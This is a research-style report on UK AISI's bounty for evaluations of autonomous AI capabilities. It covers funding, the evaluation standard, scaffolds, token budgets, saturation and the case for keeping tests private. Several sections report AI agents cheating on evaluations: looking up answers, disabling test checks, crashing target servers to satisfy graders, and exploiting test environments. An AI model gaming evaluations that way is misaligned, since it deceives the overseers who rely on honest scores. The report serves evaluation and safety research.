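The connection between the contract and the bounty is an inference from the contract's purpose and dates, because the notice doesn't use the word "bounty". According to the description on Contracts Finder, UK AISI needed outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", and the contract paid for administering a fund for this. The contract began 15 days before the bounty opened and ended 16 days after the last date for submissions. The supplier's business is also consistent with the connection. In *Smarter Society*, an Enterprise League directory entry, the company describes itself as a grant administrator that handles schemes for government and charities from design to payment.

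Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many government contracts end on 31 March, the last day of the financial year, so the end date may have had nothing to do with the bounty's timetable. The fund also seems to have been broader than the bounty. The notice refers to dangerous capabilities in general, whereas the bounty sought only evaluations of autonomous systems. The notice also mentions research into jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and into whether models comply with harmful requests, and UK AISI may have spent part of the fund on such work.

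The whole £2.3 million would have bought about 135 evaluations at the top of the indicated range (£15,000 each, plus £2,000 for computing) or 460 at the bottom (£5,000 each in all). These are upper limits at each price. Smarter Society's fee, any scaffolds, any work on refusals and the computing awards to builders whose tests failed would all have reduced the number. If half the builders in Stage 2 had failed, for example, each accepted test would have cost UK AISI £4,000 in computing awards, and the 135 would have dropped to 121.

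The calculation also assumes that the £2.3 million included the payments to builders, though the notice doesn't separate those payments from the company's fee. Most of the money was probably meant for the builders, because £2.3 million would be a very high fee for five months of administrative work by a firm that Enterprise League lists with 10 to 20 employees.

The £2.3 million was a substantial sum compared with the work the institute had done by then. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that their team had spent "thousands of hours" on its evaluation suites. At £200 an hour, £2.3 million would buy at most 11,500 hours of development. If the fund paid for the bounty, the institute was prepared to buy roughly as much outside work as its own team had done in its first year, while its technical staff still decided which submissions were good enough.

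### A design sprint and a late applicant

Arcadia Impact, which also runs an open-source collection of tests for Inspect, organised a one-day event in London to help people apply for UK AISI's bounty. The event page, *AI Evaluations*, advertised up to 60 places and £3,400 in prizes, and 49 people signed up to attend. The organisers wanted every team to design an evaluation and submit it to the bounty by the end of the day.

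Participants spent the morning in two workshops. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI, one of the staff behind the bounty, explained the institute's evaluation strategy, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, taught evaluation design. The teams then had four and a half hours to work. Arcadia Impact suggested groups of two or three, so 49 people would have produced roughly 16 to 25 designs if everyone came and joined a group. UK AISI has not said how many designs it received from the event or how many it took further.

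A panel chose winners that evening, and Arcadia Impact warned that the panel's choice was separate from UK AISI's. The sprint was a small prize competition that fed into the bounty. The institute could later reject a team that had won a prize, or accept one that hadn't. The prizes came to about £69 per person signed up, so most people presumably came for the workshops, the contacts or the chance of the larger payment.

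The organisers welcomed people without technical skills and especially encouraged specialists in chip manufacturing, digital forensics, consumer finance, national security and critical infrastructure. Such expertise suited the subjects on offer, which included self-replication, how an AI system might acquire dangerous resources, and how it might compromise the development and safety checking of AI. An experienced payment fraud investigator, for example, may know more about how an agent could obtain money than someone who trains language models. That knowledge was enough for Stage 1, which required a design but no code. Such a person would have needed a programmer for Stage 2, and UK AISI's offer to introduce applicants to one another may have helped them find one.

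Applying alone was harder. Emergent Behaviour's *Getting started with model evaluations* is a blog post by someone who found the bounty two days before the deadline, while taking an AI safety course. The blogger had little experience with Inspect but found it easy to install. The example code called the model more often than expected and hit the provider's usage limit after 100 samples, so the blogger cut the test to five samples and resolved to estimate costs in advance next time. The £2,000 computing award would have mattered to someone paying their own bills.

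The blogger spent much of the available time learning to write code that Stage 1 didn't require. They had read the bounty page too hastily and noticed only on returning to it that UK AISI wanted a design first. They were also unsure how big an evaluation had to be, and asked whether "a few breaking prompts" would be enough if they came with a dataset and a scoring program. A newcomer would have had to infer a rough answer from the revised price range. The lowest indicated payment assumed around 30 hours of development, while someone could write a few prompts in an afternoon.

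The blogger also had difficulty choosing a subject. They had been building a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries, and considered testing whether harmless-looking prompts could make such a system run unauthorised queries, but companies already sold tests of that kind. At the end of the post, the blogger plans to read more about deception and doesn't mention applying. One person's experience can't show how typical these problems were, but it suggests that two question sessions in the first week were of limited use to people who arrived in the last week.

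### The missing results

A search of UK AISI's website found no figures for how many people applied, how many reached Stage 2, how many evaluations the institute accepted or how much it paid for them. It is also unclear whether the institute bought or licensed any scaffolds. Ilott and Leung's review of the institute's first year mentions the programme in one sentence, but it came out eight days after the launch, when there were no results to report.

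The institute has published more about its other funding programmes. It announced 20 recipients of Systemic AI Safety grants in April 2025 and the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project in February 2026. Three months after opening its Challenge Fund, it said it had received over a hundred applications. Its list of organisational posts up to February 2026 includes the bounty's launch but no announcement of results.

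Confidentiality could explain part of this. UK AISI had reason not to describe tests it meant to keep private, and naming the builders might have revealed what the tests covered. But it could have published the number of accepted tests without revealing anything about them. The programme may have produced little, or the staff may have moved on to other work after the institute changed its name and focus in February 2025, a month before the final deadline. No public evidence shows which of these explanations is right.

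Some of the purchased work may have ended up in tests the institute later described as its own. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed a benchmark for early signs of self-replication among the year's achievements, and Wang and colleagues had used self-replication as their example when they asked for submissions. However, the subject was already a priority for the institute's staff, so they could equally have built the benchmark without help from the bounty.

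UK AISI continued to buy outside help with evaluations of autonomous systems. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, more than twice the value of the earlier fund contract. Find a Tender (2025), another government notice site, published the award on 3 July 2025, less than four months after the bounty's last submission date. This time the institute chose one supplier under a procurement contract. The open call may have disappointed the institute, or it may have worked and the institute now wanted a steadier source of tests. The new contract also covered cyber-security, so it may simply have been for a different job.

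## What a submitted evaluation or scaffold had to do

Black and colleagues' *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* divided its rules for submitted tests into requirements and recommendations. A test had to meet the requirements before UK AISI would accept it. UK AISI separately set out the criteria that affected the size of the payment.

Under the standard, an evaluation usually has several variants (also called samples), each a single instance of the test. In the invoice task, each variant might be a folder with a different set of invoices. Similar variants form a category.

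### Required and recommended rules

| Rule | Status | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test in Inspect, following UK AISI's template | Required | Staff cannot run the test alongside the rest of the suite |
| Score automatically, with no manual step | Required | Results depend on who does the marking |
| Include a log of a person or a leading model completing at least one sample, and one per category | Required | Every model scores zero because the task is impossible |
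| Run the test on a leading model and read the logs | Required | A tool fault or failed connection looks like a lack of ability |
| Write tests for any custom tool or scoring program | Required | A bug marks right answers as wrong |
| Supply structured metadata and notes on upkeep | Required | Staff cannot sort or repair the test later |
| Do not encourage the agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world | Required | The test itself causes harm |
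| Use pass or fail as the main score, with more detailed scores beside it | Recommended | Nobody can tell whether a middling score counts as success |
| Let a model mark answers only by matching them to known ones | Recommended | The marks are inaccurate or biased |
| Measure one capability | Recommended | A model fails for an unrelated reason |
| Replace changing websites with fixed copies | Recommended | The same model gets different scores on different days |
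| Split long tasks into subtasks, and keep one full task | Recommended | A zero hides partial ability |
| Ask an expert how they would do the task | Recommended | The test measures the wrong thing or misjudges the difficulty |
| Make the test hard enough to last 12 to 24 months | Recommended | The test stops telling models apart soon after purchase |

Black and colleagues gave reasons for some of these rules, such as those on model marking, single capabilities and expert advice. The other reasons in the table follow from how such tests work. Builders also had to include a canary string, a code that helps show whether a test has leaked into a model's training data.

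A program or a quick look at the files is enough to check most of the requirements. The recommendations need more judgement, because no program can determine whether a task measures one capability or will still be hard in two years. That may be why Black and colleagues made them optional, but as a result a test can meet every requirement and still produce a score with very little information about the model.

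### A train ticket task, before and after repair

Suppose a builder wants to test whether an agent can navigate a website. In the first draft, the agent has to use a real ticket site to find a good-value train from Leeds to London for next Tuesday morning, then write the traveller a friendly email about it. A second language model reads the email and scores it out of ten.

That mark combines website use, fare comparison and writing. An agent might get six for finding the best train but writing a stiff email, or for writing a charming email about the wrong train. "Good-value" also has no right answer for the marker to check against. Black and colleagues discouraged numerical ratings by models because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

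The test also changes from day to day. Fares often rise as the travel date approaches, "next Tuesday" refers to a different date each week, and the company may redesign its site. If one model averages four in March and another averages seven in June, the builder can't tell whether the newer model is better or the website became easier to use.

Even so, this draft could meet all the requirements, because its faults concern only the recommendations. Grading by a model counts as automatic scoring. The standard permits live websites if the builder adds a test that they load correctly. An agent that only looks up fares does no harm.

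To repair it, the builder tests only one capability, finding the item on a website that meets several conditions. They make a small imitation ticket site with a fixed timetable and run it in the sandbox. The new instruction is to find the cheapest ticket for a train that reaches London before noon on 4 March 2025, and to save the departure time and price in a file. A scoring program compares these with the right answer and returns a pass or a fail. It accepts "7:15", "07.15" and "7.15 am", so that a correct answer doesn't fail because of its formatting. Other scores record whether the agent opened the right date and reached the list of fares, so a failed run still provides some information.

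The builder then asks someone who sells rail tickets how they would do the task. The seller points out that two tickets for separate parts of a journey can cost less than one ticket for the whole journey. If the imitation site sells such tickets, the builder's expected answer is wrong, and an agent that finds the cheaper combination will be marked wrong. The builder can either correct the answer or rule out combinations in the instruction.

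An agent can also pass by guessing. If the site lists 12 morning trains, an agent that picks one at random passes about 8% of the time. With 60 trains, that falls to less than 2%. If the builder makes the number of trains a setting, UK AISI can make the test harder as models improve. Black and colleagues considered tests with adjustable difficulty ideal.

For quality assurance, the builder had to run a leading model on the evaluation and submit the log of one successful run. Each category of variants, such as journeys by direct train and journeys with a change, needed its own log. This was a low bar, because one success in a category of 20 variants leaves 19 that nobody may have completed, and a mistake in any of them would lower every model's score. METR's bounty was stricter, because a second person had to work through the task from its instructions.

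Reading the other logs can catch some of those mistakes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes UK AISI's own review of 6,390 agent transcripts. The reviewers found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can lower a score even when the model has the ability being tested. On the ticket site, a log might show an agent repeatedly pressing a "next page" button that the builder forgot to connect.

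Black and colleagues were mainly concerned with tests that make a model look weaker than it is, and the standard has no rule against shortcuts that make it look stronger. If the imitation site stores its fares in a file that the agent can open, the agent can pass by sorting the file, and the test won't measure whether it can use the site. *Best Practice* (2026) reports that models have found solution files that testers left behind, looked up answers online and removed checks that their work was failing. The guide comes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A standard written today would probably require builders to look for cheating.

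The repair also has a drawback, because it removes the email. If the institute had wanted to measure how well agents write to people, the repaired test would be more reliable but less useful. The network's guide warns that testers who decide to automate scoring tend to choose things that a machine can score easily. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a sample, which Black and colleagues did not require.

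### What UK AISI asked of scaffolds

People offering scaffolds had much less guidance. UK AISI wanted them to submit Inspect solvers and any tools the solvers needed. A solver is the part of an Inspect evaluation that works on the task, and it typically contains the agent. Because solvers are separate from tasks, staff could try one scaffold on many tests without rewriting them.

The scaffold also had to improve performance on relevant planning, execution and coding tasks. Wang and colleagues asked for "state-of-the-art" scaffolds but gave no minimum improvement on the bounty page, so a seller might not have known whether a gain of three percentage points was worth submitting. Converting an existing scaffold to Inspect was a clearer job because the buyer could compare the converted version with the original.

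Black and colleagues told people building evaluations to use Inspect's basic agent unless writing their own would materially improve performance. Most evaluations would then use the same simple agent, which the institute could later replace with a better one. A scaffold built only for the ticket site would have been a poor purchase, because its extra instructions might not help with any other task.

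### How much scaffolds change the score

A good scaffold made a large difference when the bounty opened. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used SWE-bench, a software repair test, to compare the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. The difference was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a similar result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort.

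The difference had narrowed by the time of the trends report. UK AISI's staff couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, scores were approaching the test's ceiling, or scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the newest models. On its cyber tasks, the institute still gained nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving one model's scaffold. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the unoptimised scaffold needed. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Model developers usually charge by the token, so a purchased scaffold could lower the cost of testing as well as raise scores.

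Starace ran a more controlled comparison in 2026, testing three scaffolds with five models on the two easier levels of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another wrote a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions with each pairing of scaffold and model, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

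The scaffold's effect varied widely between models. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were 4 points apart on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap on the harder questions was 28 points if Starace left out runs that hit a software fault, and 14 if those runs counted as failures. The results did not support Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

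Some of the gap may come from the tools, since the alternating scaffold had a web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor. This difference is a flaw in an experiment about how to organise an agent's work, but it matters less to a buyer, who would also get the tools. Starace also worked alone and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the sizes of these gaps need confirmation.

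For safety benchmarks, scaffolds seem to matter less on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, on questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and flattery. Across 60,112 scored answers, two scaffolds changed the overall result by less than two points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because it split up multiple-choice questions and dropped the answer options.

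The way Gringras asked and marked the questions often had a bigger effect. Switching from multiple choice to open answers, which also changed the marking method, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras also found that a simple keyword check for refusals would have changed four out of five findings and reversed some of them. Most of the questions didn't require tools, so a scaffold had less to add than on an agent task. Still, the results support the care that Black and colleagues took over scoring, because a careless scoring program could lose an institute more accuracy than it gained by paying for a better scaffold.

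### How much the computing budget changes the score

A tester also has to decide how long an agent may work, usually by limiting its tokens. The 2024 standard has no rule on this limit. At UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and any correct one counted. They learned whether each answer was right in one condition, but only that the system had saved it in the other.

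| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
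| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual limits explain some of these differences. Testers already gave agents high limits on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a rise of about 25% for software tasks, but its comparison starts at 1 million tokens. The usual limit doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because it is tiny and raising it still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

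Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. On a test with few possible answers, such feedback would make the result unreliable. An agent on the ticket site, for example, could always pass by submitting all 12 morning trains. A tester who allows many attempts therefore needs to know whether real users could also check each attempt, as someone looking for a bug often can by running the program.

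In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the cyber-security tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost roughly $3,550 per model. The institute's staff cautioned that they had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

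UK AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models in mid-2026, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

UK AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5 million limit for comparisons over time, while acknowledging that it understates what models can do. A fixed limit makes sense for these comparisons, because otherwise an apparent improvement could come from raising the limit. The institute also needs the higher limit to find out what a determined user could achieve, and it now tests models at several limits.

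### Staying hard for 12 to 24 months

An evaluation is saturated when the best models score so high that it can't distinguish between them. Black and colleagues wanted "some confidence" that this would not happen within 12 to 24 months. For work submitted at the March 2025 deadline, that meant avoiding saturation until between March 2026 and March 2027.

The institute had a financial reason to want evaluations that lasted. One that cost £15,000, plus £2,000 for computing, works out at about £710 a month if it lasts two years, but about £2,830 a month if it lasts six months, after which staff have to find a replacement.

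A dangerous capability test is still useful after it saturates, because if every new model passes, the institute learns that the skill is now common. But the test no longer provides early warning, and the institute needs a harder one to detect more advanced capabilities.

AI progress on cyber-security tasks shows roughly how hard a test has to be to last. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, using the 2.5 million token limit, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about 6-fold in 12 months and 34-fold in 24. If the best models could just manage a 20-minute task when a builder started work, the test would need tasks of about 2 hours to last one year and more than 11 hours to last two. Tasks in other fields may follow a different trend.

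That conflicts with the quality check. If no current model can complete an 11-hour task, a person has to do it to prove that it's possible. UK AISI's indicated payments covered only about 30 to 75 hours of development, so one such run could use 15% to 37% of the time. The builder can avoid this run by making the difficulty adjustable. A model can then complete an easy version, which shows that the software works, and the builder can include harder versions for later. But nobody will have shown that the hardest versions are possible.

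UK AISI has not published scores for any test it said it bought through the bounty. The closest comparison is *RepliBench*, a self-replication benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. It has 20 groups of tasks, and five of its ten authors had also helped write the evaluation standard. UK AISI announced *RepliBench* on 22 April 2025, just over five weeks after the bounty's last submission date.

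At launch, the best model already had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted, according to UK AISI's *RepliBench* announcement. This measure is generous, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds just 7% of the time will pass at least once in ten tries about half the time.

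The trends report gives success rates on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 scored below 5%, while two models scored above 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did better on the early stages of self-replication than on later stages. UK AISI stressed that the tasks were simplified, so a high score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world.

At 60%, the benchmark as a whole could still distinguish between models. If scores had kept rising linearly, they would have reached about 75% in March 2026 and nearly 100% in March 2027, so the benchmark would have remained useful for a year, but barely for two. Progress is rarely linear, though, and the last few tasks may be much harder than the rest. Individual tests may also have saturated much earlier, because an average of 60% can include some tests that models nearly always pass and others they nearly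 always fail.

UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no later RepliBench result. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, an independent tracker, lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and shows 13 months without an update. Without newer scores, it's impossible to tell whether the benchmark met its authors' recommendation. The institute may well have run it privately on later models.

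Another self-replication test suggests faster change. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, gives success rates from May 2026 of 6% for Claude Opus 4, 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored zero, and GPT-5.4 scored 33%. The percentages appear to exclude runs in which the model refused, which leaves only 36 or 37 runs for each Claude model. The results also cover only one target, and Wizwand is a secondary source. But Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5, and a builder choosing a difficulty level in early 2025 could hardly have allowed for such a large jump.

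## Why the evaluations were kept private

UK AISI published its evaluation standard, code template and the bounty's general subjects online, but it kept the tests private. Builders worked in private copies of the template, and accepted tests went into the institute's private collection. Wang and colleagues wrote that the programme would help the institute assess future models, which suggests one reason for secrecy, since a test is less useful once a model has seen it. Neither they nor Black and colleagues, who wrote the standard, stated that reason explicitly. The arguments for secrecy therefore have to come mostly from the wider literature, and some of them don't apply well to this bounty.

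### What a canary string can detect

Black and colleagues explicitly raised one concern, that the tests could end up in training data. They required every builder to include the same canary string in each test's README file. The string has 36 characters, nearly all of them random, so nobody would type it by accident. If a tester enters the first half and a model supplies the second, the model has almost certainly encountered the string before. Failure to complete it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

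Developers can also prevent contamination by searching their training data for the string and deleting any file that contains it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that this method depends on trainers knowing about the string and acting on it. A developer who wants to inflate a score can ignore the string.

The string is more useful for a private test than for a public one, because developers can search for it without having seen the test. They usually look for leaked tests by comparing their training data with copies of the tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes how the models' developers indexed the questions and answers of 208 benchmarks and searched for any matching run of eight tokens. They removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. Both this method and a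 search for the string miss tasks that someone has paraphrased or translated.

UK AISI's string had weaknesses too. Submissions had to include it only in the README, so a task file could leak without it. Every submission carried the same code, so a positive result wouldn't show which test had leaked. Black and colleagues also printed the code on the public page of the standard, where a model could have learned it without seeing any test. A different, unpublished code in every file would have solved these problems, but honest developers couldn't have used it to filter the tests out of their training data. Publishing the code let them do that, but made it weaker evidence that other developers had trained on the tests.

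### Contamination, before and during the test

Contamination inflates a model's score. On a dangerous capability evaluation, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, causing a false alarm rather than a missed threat. False alarms are still a problem, because UK AISI's staff can spend weeks following up a worrying automated result. After a few false alarms, developers might also take the next warning less seriously.

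Public tests do become contaminated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. Filtering training data for quality can make even a small leak worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, tested the filters developers use to select high-quality text. One widely used filter ranked benchmark questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents made a leaked question about 20 times more likely to appear in training.

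Keeping a test off the web removes this risk, but it doesn't hide the test from the company whose model is being tested. Someone has to send the model the tasks, and a developer running the model on its own servers could store them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that many providers let customers switch off such storage, but that the tester then has to trust them. UK AISI's builders faced this problem before submitting their work, because they had to run their tests on a leading model and check the logs. For most of them, that would have meant using a commercial provider, and the standard has no rule about storage settings.

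An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's past transcripts for cases in which an agent had succeeded by cheating. They divided the cases into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

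| Benchmark | What agents did | Type of cheating | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Crashed the target server and left the intended weakness alone | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

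Secrecy helps prevent solution contamination, because people can't post a walkthrough of a task they have never seen. But the most common form of cheating by far was grader gaming, which occurred on a benchmark that CAISI labels as internal. Secrecy doesn't fix a scoring program that accepts a crashed server as a successful attack, and an outsider might have spotted the fault sooner if the program had been public.

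These rates are small, but they are lower bounds, and other testers found more cheating. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, the background page to the same work, cites Scale AI, an evaluation company that found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's own figures from July 2026, in which five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, including failed attempts.

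By cutting off an agent's internet access, testers can stop many look-ups without hiding the test. UK AISI tightened its controls on access in autumn 2026, though it did so because agents had acted against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Hiding the answers isn't a complete defence either. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, according to The Indian Express.

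### Training towards the test

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that developers may deliberately put public tests into their training data, or keep submitting models and report only the best result. On an ordinary benchmark, they would do this to get a higher score, but a developer would usually prefer a low score on a test of self-replication. Training towards such a test would mean teaching the model to fail or refuse its tasks while leaving the broader ability intact, so a model trained to refuse UK AISI's forty invoices might still process other invoices.

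This error would be worse than a false alarm because it would hide a real danger. UK AISI has some protection against it even with public tests, since it asks developers for versions of their models without refusal training. The developers' motive is also fairly weak while testing is voluntary and the institute can't block a release. Consequences for poor results would strengthen that motive, and some already exist. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirms that the company uses evaluations in its deployment and safety decisions.

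Keeping an evaluation private hides its tasks but not necessarily its subject. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) accepts that closed benchmarks can delay direct training on a test, but adds that developers still have reasons to practise privately and publish only flattering results. Anyone who read the bounty page knew that UK AISI wanted tests of self-replication, so a developer could have trained its model to avoid that whole subject. If the training worked, though, the model would have become safer in that respect, and a lower score would be correct.

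### Hazardous content and national security

Some evaluations contain information that is dangerous to publish. A test that asks a model how to grow a harmful virus must include the right answer for scoring, and that answer could help someone grow the virus. Developers of biological tests therefore often sort them by hazard. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, uses public tests, private tests of skills that have both good and harmful uses, and private tests that correspond directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. SafeBench similarly published benchmarks by default and decided case by case whether to publish dangerous ones.

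The argument applies to only part of what UK AISI was buying. The bounty was for tests of autonomous agents, and Black and colleagues told builders to simulate unsafe actions or test harmless parts of them. Publishing an imitation ticket site, or a mock cloud company where an agent has to open an account, would teach a criminal very little. A full log of an agent getting past an identity check could be more useful to a criminal. A strong scaffold could be riskier still, because it might make an agent better at many tasks, including harmful ones.

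National security is a separate argument for keeping evaluations private, since even a harmless test can reveal what a government is worried about. According to NIST, CAISI is currently responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and for working with defence and intelligence agencies on methods. Much security testing therefore takes place without classified material. UK AISI's bounty probably involved no classified material, because Wang and colleagues invited applications through an online form and mentioned no security clearance.

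For the bounty, this argument applies more to the whole collection of tests than to any single one. A complete list would show which dangers the institute checks for and which it overlooks, and an attacker might learn from detailed results which model to use. But the institute had already said publicly that it needed more tests of autonomous systems. It presumably thought a broader suite was worth that disclosure.

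### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't rerun a private test or check it for mistakes, and recent audits suggest they would find many. OpenAI examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the software benchmark it had recommended in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each task. The researcher, assisted by the agents, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

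Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected working solutions. Others had misleading instructions, or tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Over eight months, the leading models' pass rate on the tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The score doesn't show whether the model guessed the missing details, benefited from weak tests or remembered the original code.

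An independent audit of the whole benchmark found that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable, according to the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Publishing the benchmark let several groups find its faults but didn't get them fixed.

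Errors in a mostly private benchmark can go unnoticed until its owner looks for them, as happened with FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark and has published 12 of the problems. Mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation's AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them by May 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrections and 12 removals after human checks, together 42% of the original 350 problems.

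The 42% and 30% figures don't show that private tests are worse than public ones, because Epoch AI counted every problem it corrected or removed, OpenAI counted tasks it considered broken, and mathematics problems go wrong differently from software tasks. The two audits do show that many faults remain after experts write a test and it goes through a quality check. UK AISI's standard required one successful run per category of a test, which wouldn't have caught most of the faults OpenAI found.

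A defender of secrecy can reply that Epoch AI found its errors without publishing the problems. OpenAI also notes that such flaws are easier to detect now because models can help inspect the tasks. An institute could hire outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. If five people each spent an hour on a test at the bounty's rates, the review would add £500 to £1,000 to a price of £3,000 to £15,000. UK AISI would need to tell the reviewers to look for weak scoring as well as impossible tasks, because the two distort scores in different directions.

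Some faults take a specialist to notice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple features such as a sequence's length, without the biological understanding the tests are supposed to measure. A small institute is unlikely to employ an expert in every such field, and it can hire one only if it already suspects a problem.

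Confidential reviews also do little for outsiders. If UK AISI reported that a model could perform most of the steps of self-replication, the developer might object that the tasks were too easy, and a member of parliament couldn't judge who was right. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives a real example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required more than looking up facts. The study recommends publishing one sample question, with the dangerous details removed if necessary, which would give away little of the test.

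### Why Inspect Evals was open

UK AISI itself argued for openness eight days after it launched the bounty. On 13 November 2024 it announced Inspect Evals, a public collection of dozens of evaluations that it had built with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire complained that organisations had been building the same tests separately, which left the tests without peer review. The collection lets anyone run a test on any model with a single command, and the institute invited the public to contribute more evaluations.

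In the same month, an outside programmer could write an Inspect evaluation for the public collection, or write one for the private suite with a chance of being paid. Both used the same software format, so format can't explain why only the suite was kept private. Danger alone can't explain it either, because the public collection included Cybench and a set of hacking challenges from Google DeepMind, both of which test skills an attacker would want.

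A better explanation is that the decision depended on whether a test was already public. Most of the named items in Inspect Evals, such as GAIA and SWE-bench, were well-known benchmarks published by other researchers. Converting them to Inspect revealed nothing new and let other groups compare their results. The bounty was for "novel" evaluations, which would lose their novelty on publication. Neither announcement states such a rule, so this is an inference, and the two programmes may simply have reflected different teams' preferences.

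On that reasoning, the case for keeping a test private weakens as the test ages. Once most models pass it, it provides little early warning for the institute to protect, while outsiders could still learn from its design. An institute could publish its saturated tests and keep the newer ones private, unless the old tests contained dangerous material or shared parts with the new ones.

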